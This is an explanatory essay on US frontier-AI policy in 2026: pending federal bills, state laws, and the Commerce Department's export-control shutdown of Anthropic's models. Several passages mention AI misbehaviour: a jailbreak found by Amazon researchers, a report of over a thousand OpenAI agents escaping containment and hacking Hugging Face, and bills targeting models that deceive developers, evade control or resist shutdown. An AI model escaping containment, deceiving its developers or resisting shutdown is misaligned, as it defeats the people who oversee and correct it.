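# Would a new federal AI agency do more harm than congressional inaction?

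## What exactly is being compared?

The United States has no federal statute that governs the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Members of Congress have been proposing one since 2023, and many of their proposals would create a new federal agency to make and enforce rules for the companies that build these systems.

At its simplest, the dispute is over whether a badly designed agency would be worse than no statute at all. People who fear the agency expect a Congress with little technical expertise to write a poor law, and expect the resulting regulator to block useful work, protect the largest companies from competition, or do whatever the president wants. Others worry that without a statute, companies will build and release dangerous systems while no accountable official has clear authority to stop them. Both fears could be justified, so the question is which outcome would do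 more harm, and the answer depends a good deal on which agency and which kind of inaction a person has in mind.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and only a few large developers make them. That definition is too vague for a law, because companies need to know whether the law applies to them. Legislators have mostly used criteria that are easier to measure. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, both set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would instead cover a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator offering it to others, according to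 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Each way of deciding which models the law covers has a drawback. A threshold based on sales misses a model that a developer uses only internally. A threshold based on computing misses a dangerous model trained with little computing. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators that year he preferred thresholds based on what a model can do. Someone would then have to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

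### How a federal agency gets its powers

A federal agency can do only what Congress has authorised. Congress passes a statute that creates the agency, specifies who runs it and lists what it may demand and from whom. Congress usually leaves some details to the agency, which lawyers call delegation. In AI, those details would include much of what matters, such as which tests a model has to pass.

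Creating an agency and funding it are separate steps. The Constitution bars the government from spending money that Congress has not appropriated, and Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, so an agency can exist in law with hardly any staff. But Congress lets some regulators support themselves with fees from the firms they oversee.

The agency then writes rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final version with its reasons. This often takes more than a year, though Congress can set a deadline (the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days). Once the rules are in force, the agency enforces them with the tools the statute provides, such as inspections, document demands, fines and orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20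 million a day for a company that defied an emergency order.

Companies can then challenge the rule in court, where a federal judge can strike it down if it goes beyond the statute or if the agency has not adequately explained it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a vaguely drafted AI law would leave more to the courts than it would have a few years earlier. Congress can also overturn a regulation through a fast-track procedure that requires only a simple majority in each chamber, although Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be ‘Mr Veto’* points out that the president still has to sign.

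### Licences, audits and emergency orders

Under licensing, nobody may build or release a covered model until a regulator approves it. Drugs and nuclear power plants work this way.

An independent auditor checks a company's safety practices while the company carries on its work. Some laws call the auditor an independent verification organization. The auditor can report failings but usually cannot stop a release.

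An emergency order is a government order to suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent grave risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue one after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

If the government does nothing, whether from caution, slowness or a lack of staff, a company cannot release its model under licensing but can under audits or emergency powers. A licensing body is therefore more likely to block or delay a product that would have done good (false rejection), while a body that can only step in after release is more likely to allow a product that proves harmful (false approval).

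How a bill is drafted can change this. In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that a company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. On paper this looks much like a licence, but the company would not need explicit approval.

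### What "inaction" and "a new agency" cover

Congressional inaction means that Congress passes no statute on frontier models, while the states and the president continue to make rules. States were passing more AI laws by mid-2026 even though President Donald Trump had warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme, in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under the order, the scheme cannot be interpreted as a licensing requirement.

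Officials have also intervened more directly. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the government forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of an OpenAI model. Courts can hold developers liable for harm under ordinary law. In this comparison, congressional inaction means relying on this mixture of measures.

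A new agency is a federal body that Congress creates by statute, with its own power to make or enforce rules for AI. Such agencies could vary widely in strength. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework near the strong end, proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones, every charter would need fresh approval after ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. An agency at the weak end might only collect incident reports and fine companies that fail to file them. An argument against the Jayapal framework may not apply at all to an agency that collects reports.

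Agencies also differ in how independent they are of the president. Congress has given the heads of some agencies removal protection, which bars the president from firing them without cause. Outlook India's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Strategy* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* allowed Trump to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. It is therefore uncertain how much removal protection Congress can still offer.

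Congress can also act without creating a new body. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to existing departments. The government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is an office in the Commerce Department.

### From the 2023 hearing to the 2026 midterms

The best-known early call for a licensing agency came from Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, which would itself have needed a licence. Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked him what he would do, and Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023).

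Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the plan to licensing nuclear plants. He wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The law firm Pillsbury lists Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the idea's other supporters that day.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed, telling Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency. The Associated Press (2023) reported that she wanted to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that Altman's licensing proposal was not ready.

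Several frameworks and task forces followed, but no law. In September 2023 the two senators who had led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. A bipartisan Senate working group under Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, brought in technology executives and in 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. The House had its own bipartisan task force of 24 members. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and Trump rescinded it soon after he returned to office. Altman's tone also shifted, and by May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

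The bills of 2026 were more concrete. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft grew into the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is now reworking. In September, the Senate blocked a bill that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown mechanism (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Its sponsor was Kennedy, the senator who had put the question to Altman three years earlier.

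Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Schumer's spokeswoman has promised comprehensive AI legislation. There is some interest among Republicans too. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until the handover, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

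Trump sees less need for a law. On September 14 he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Acharya and Jackson, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*). Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. Congress has overridden one of the 12 vetoes Trump has issued across his two terms.

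If every member votes and every Democrat votes yes, an AI bill needs four Republican senators to reach Trump's desk. Overriding his veto would take eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans. Trump has left some room for compromise. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto" and that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Still, any agency that Congress creates in 2027 or 2028 will almost certainly need either Trump's acceptance or the votes of about forty Republicans to override him. Many of the agencies people argue about would have neither.

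### Who holds which view

One camp expects a new agency to do net harm. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said in July 2026 that there would be no "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them. PYMNTS reported that he objected because developers would have to hire lawyers before they could release anything, and because this kind of central regulator would throw "sand in the gears". Trump is in this camp too, since he argues that any further restrictions would damage the industry and help China.

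Opponents of a new agency have to show that the one Congress would probably create would do more harm than it prevented, not just that regulators make mistakes. The harms it could do include false rejections, political misuse and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. The benefit is the harm it would prevent beyond what states, courts and existing agencies already prevent.

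Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, think inaction is worse. Their bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Sanders has said Congress is "way, way, way behind" in protecting people from AI.

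Supporters of a new agency need to show not only that AI is dangerous, but also that serious harms would occur despite existing state laws, lawsuits and presidential orders, that a federal regulator could prevent those harms, and that the regulator Congress created would resemble the one they have in mind. A weak agency could leave the danger unchanged and persuade the public that someone was dealing with it.

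Other legislators want Congress to act without creating a new agency. Gottheimer's bill, which provides for reviews by the National Security Agency, is a clear example. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader until January, seems from his public remarks to belong in this group. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he has urged a "light touch" and has worked with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill that would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight.

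These legislators must show that existing departments have the expertise, staff and legal authority for the work, or could acquire them sooner than a new agency. They must also explain why an office inside the Commerce Department or the National Security Agency would be less exposed to capture, delay and presidential pressure than a separate regulator.

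## What would the proposed regulators be able to do?

Most of the bills and drafts in circulation in December 2026 would give the federal government some way to stop a dangerous model. They differ in how serious the danger has to be, who makes the decision, and how soon a company can challenge it in court. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

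| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new cabinet-level agency, after an automatic pause | The model is superintelligent, or the agency has no rules yet | In both houses since September 2026 |
| El-Sayed framework | Not specified, though it includes an independent agency | Superintelligence, or AI that designs more capable AI | Framework only |
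| Khanna's planned bill | Not specified | The model could design more capable AI, and federal safeguards are missing | Not yet in Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | The secretary of commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | In House committees since July 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | The federal government, with a right to challenge it in court | The model is unsafe | In negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | With lawmakers since October 2026 |

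### Bans and new agencies

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written its rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

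The first definition doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, and a regulator who chose the average person could plausibly ban models that companies already sell. Crowell & Moring gives different criteria for the same bill, including whether a system can speed up AI research or break into secured computer systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. If the ability to break in were enough by itself, the ban would cover some existing models as soon as it took effect.

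The sponsors' documents also differ on what happens to a model that can resist being shut down. In the summary, this is a dangerous capability that the company removes under the agency's supervision. In the press release from Senator Sanders's office, the ban covers any system with this ability, so the company would have to give up the model.

The pause has no end date. Before the agency could start writing its rules, the president would presumably have to nominate someone to run it, the Senate would have to confirm that person, and Congress would have to fund its staff. A president who disliked the agency could prolong the pause by not nominating anyone.

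Once it was running, the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise it. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The bill's summary has no provision on appeals or state AI laws. Developers could probably still sue, unless the bill prohibited it.

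Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, without releasing the full text. They had not formally introduced it by mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, but Crowell & Moring reports that they introduced it in both houses that month.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Michigan Senate seat in November, has built on their proposal. His framework would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. It includes an independent AI safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches. Crowell & Moring's account doesn't specify which companies the agency would cover, what penalties it could impose or how a developer could appeal.

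Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Employees of AI companies could face criminal penalties for deploying "unauthorized systems" or disabling technical safeguards. The word "unauthorized" implies that an official would authorise systems, which would be a form of licensing, but it is not clear which official. The bill would also create an offence of "crimes against humanity" for deploying AI models that destroy civilian populations.

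### Government testing before release

Two Senate bills would require companies to submit their models to existing agencies for testing. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced one in July 2026. His bill defines a frontier model by its abilities rather than by the computing used to train it (Senator Warner's office, 2026). A model counts if it performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety.

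Companies would have to register these models and give the National Security Agency their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) at least 21 days before release. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

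Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had called for an independent licensing body, introduced the other, older bill in September 2025. It would give the secretary of energy 90 days to set up a mandatory testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refused to take part, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, arguing in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

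The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Unlike the testing bills, the act would do little about a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone, except make sure the company could turn it off.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal with support from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte and five co-sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Some accounts, including Crowell & Moring's, date it to June, probably because they confuse it with the discussion draft that preceded it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated June 2. The July bill expands one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI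 oversight bill introduced in House*.

The two versions would put different officials in charge. The June draft would have established CAISI in law under a director appointed by the secretary of commerce, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Representative Trahan's office. The July bill would instead create an under secretary of commerce for AI security.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report when releasing the model, including the results of its risk assessments. It would also have to tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. The bill uses that term for unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control over the model, actual catastrophic harm, and some cases in which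 a model deceives its developer. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to notify law enforcement within 24 hours.

Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are following it. They would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

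The top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Companies in this tier would also have to hire an auditor, licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The auditor would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

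In an announcement from Representative Obernolte's office, the sponsors defend the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller companies from federal red tape. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing or money, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

The power to issue emergency orders would belong to the secretary of commerce, not the under secretary, and would cover a model's development, release and internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than $1 billion in property damage, or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

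- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

The risk must also be imminent, but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On one reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A secretary who read it that way could act against many more models than if the disaster itself had to be imminent. A court might prefer a narrower reading, but it could be some time before one ruled on the question.

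The secretary could start with a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days. No court could review it during that time, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the order lapsed and no final order followed, a judge might never consider whether it was legal. To keep a model off the market for longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making new findings. Companies could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

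A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who defied one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. A company in the top tier spends at least $9 million a day on AI, so it might be able to afford one of the smaller fines.

The act would also bar all other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A company could sue if an official tried to bypass it.

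States could no longer place new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, and their protections for children. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and could sue companies for violations.

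Trahan wants to change this part. According to a *Politico* report cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. As of December 1, Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him. House Democrats won't need his vote in January, but losing the bill's lead Republican could make it harder to win Republican support in the Senate.

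### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Thune and Klobuchar are basing their bill on one they introduced in 2023, and are negotiating it with Cruz. Most of the public information about the talks comes from unnamed sources. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would cover only the most advanced models.

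Under the bill Reuters described in September, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. At the time, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers be required to work with government experts to test their models.

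Anthropic has drafted a bill too, and began showing it to lawmakers in October 2026. Its $1 billion and 50-person thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but its list of dangers appears to be shorter. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on *Politico*'s reporting, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's controls, but not chemical or nuclear weapons.

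The draft would require developers to test their frontier models, be open about the findings and submit to periodic evaluation by outside organisations registered with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. To halt a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, for an order. No other federal department or official could suspend a model. The news reports mention no fines.

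Anthropic has a direct interest in that arrangement because the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws, including California's. The company wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

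### An example: a model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose one of the largest developers finds, two weeks before a planned release, that its new model gives serious help with cyberattacks.

The Sanders–Casar bill would block the release. If the new agency had not yet written its rules, the pause would presumably also stop further work on the model. If the rules existed, the company would have to go through the agency's review, and officials would supervise the removal of the dangerous capability. The sponsors' summary gives no deadline for any of this. Companies that wanted to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems would have to wait too.

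Under the FRONTIER Act, the discovery would not by itself trigger the 72-hour report, because a worrying test result isn't a theft, a loss of control or a disaster. The company would have to follow its own published framework, which must explain how it decides whether to release a model. If its licensed auditor concluded that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, the auditor would have seven days to tell the company and the Commerce Department. The company would then have a week to describe its planned response, and the auditor another week to judge whether the plan was adequate. The under secretary would have the results three weeks after the company received the auditor's report.

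The company could release the model during those three weeks. But if the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. If the secretary issued a provisional order on day 5, the company would have until day 15 to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request, so by day 45 at the latest. The secretary would have to justify the order, but could choose the hearing officer. The provisional order would expire by day 50 at the latest. If the secretary issued a final order before then, the company could go to court, and the model would stay blocked in the meantime unless the judge decided otherwise.

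That timetable depends on having licensed auditors. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing them, and the largest companies could wait a year after the first suitable licence is issued before hiring one. The emergency powers have no such delay, so for perhaps the first 18 months the secretary could shut down a model that no licensed auditor had examined.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department's ability to act before a model's release would depend more on timing. The evaluator would have to notify the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment that found an imminent risk, but if the next assessment was months away, the department might hear nothing before the release. Once notified, the department could ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two in urgent cases. The department might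 find it harder to persuade a judge that the model could foreseeably cause $1 billion in damage, because its technical evidence would come from the developer and an evaluator the developer had paid.

### Which proposals create an agency?

The Sanders–Casar bill and El-Sayed's framework would create a new agency. Khanna's bill might, depending on who does the authorising. The Senate negotiators could still decide for or against one. Warner's board would be part of NIST, and Hawley and Blumenthal would put their testing programme in the Energy Department. Anthropic's draft reportedly creates no new regulator.

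The FRONTIER Act says very little about the office it would create within the Commerce Department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the under secretary's position comes from a single line in the definitions. Developers' fees would fund a register of large companies, but none of the bill's nine sections authorises money for the rest of the office's work.

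Even so, this under secretary would write binding rules, license the auditors and order extra assessments when they seemed necessary. Many of the hopes and fears about a new agency would therefore apply to this office too. The main differences are that the office would answer to the secretary of commerce, who would hold the emergency powers, and that it would need federal or state attorneys general to take companies to court.

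## Who governs frontier AI if Congress does nothing?

If none of those bills passes, the largest AI developers will still have to follow laws in several states and deal with a president who has already had one company's models switched off. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating them, people they harm can sue, and they have made safety promises. Trump's claim that the government already has tremendous power over AI companies depends on how effective these constraints are.

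### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to those with over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

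New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers companies of about the same size. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and the prohibition was removed.

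Two states are adding outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon begin designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, so California's vetting could also matter in Illinois.

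These laws work mainly through disclosure, incident reports and audits. A company can be fined for hiding a danger or ignoring its own framework, though $1 million is a small expense for a company spending billions a year. If its framework allows the release, a company may be able to disclose a danger and still release the model without breaking any rule.

### How the government switched off Anthropic's newest models

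The president's officials have gone much further than the states. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems.

Three days later, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even someone who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

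The cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found in Fable. Its severity is still disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

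Those were Anthropic's own tests, and it had an obvious interest in the result. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and found both extraordinarily strong.

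The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to certain trusted American organisations. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that several agencies were satisfied with Fable but that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to agree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped calm the dispute. Lutnick's department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable on July 1.

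In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A licensing agency would use the same language, although Trump had ruled out licensing under his June 2 order.

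OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners that month, at the government's request. Altman objected to "the government picking the customers" but did not mind the safety testing.

### Was it legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without the usual rulemaking. It had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

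The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported anything like a worldwide restriction on foreigners using a commercial AI model.

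The weakest point in the Commerce Department's power to govern AI through export controls is whether using a model counts as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department told companies that remote access to software was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

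Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's most likely reply, that a foreign company could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay argues that this is probably not enough. Export rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States don't cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it.

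Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. If a model's answer helps someone build a cyber weapon, the answer itself might be controlled technology. But that theory would cover only those answers, and the department restricted the whole model.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit resolved no legal questions. A plaintiff who persisted would have had a hard time, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review.

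The department could therefore try the same thing again. When a member of the House committee asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal".

### Regulation by the president

A year before the letter, the law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman called this kind of government "presidential regulation." *Presidential Regulation* (2025) describes presidents who impose economic rules directly, bypassing Congress and the normal work of agencies. Presidents can do this because Congress has given them broad powers over emergencies and national security, and because courts defer to them on foreign affairs. They also avoid most of the procedures that slow agencies down. Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that the resulting rules are "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than statutes or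 ordinary agency rules.

The June letter doesn't fit their definition perfectly. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes them as limiting the term to presidents acting on their own powers, but Lutnick used his department's powers. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the idea to the letter anyway, and the three criticisms fit what happened.

The letter was private until *Bloomberg* published it four days later. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve it. Fable was released to the public, shut down worldwide, and made available again within 22 days. During that time, the government published no standard that another developer could have followed.

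Because there was no standard, people could also suspect that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves the decision was political, but a published standard would have made the accusation much easier to check.

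The main argument for acting this way is that it is fast and easy to undo. Anthropic's models were offline within hours of the letter, far sooner than ordinary rulemaking would have allowed. If the government overreacted, the mistake lasted less than three weeks, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last longer.

That speed is an advantage over a slow agency, but a statute can also provide for it, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders show. Easy reversal also has a drawback, because a president who can lift a mistaken restriction after a private negotiation can lift a justified one the same way. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the 18-day shutdown as commercially costly and mentions critics who thought it gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

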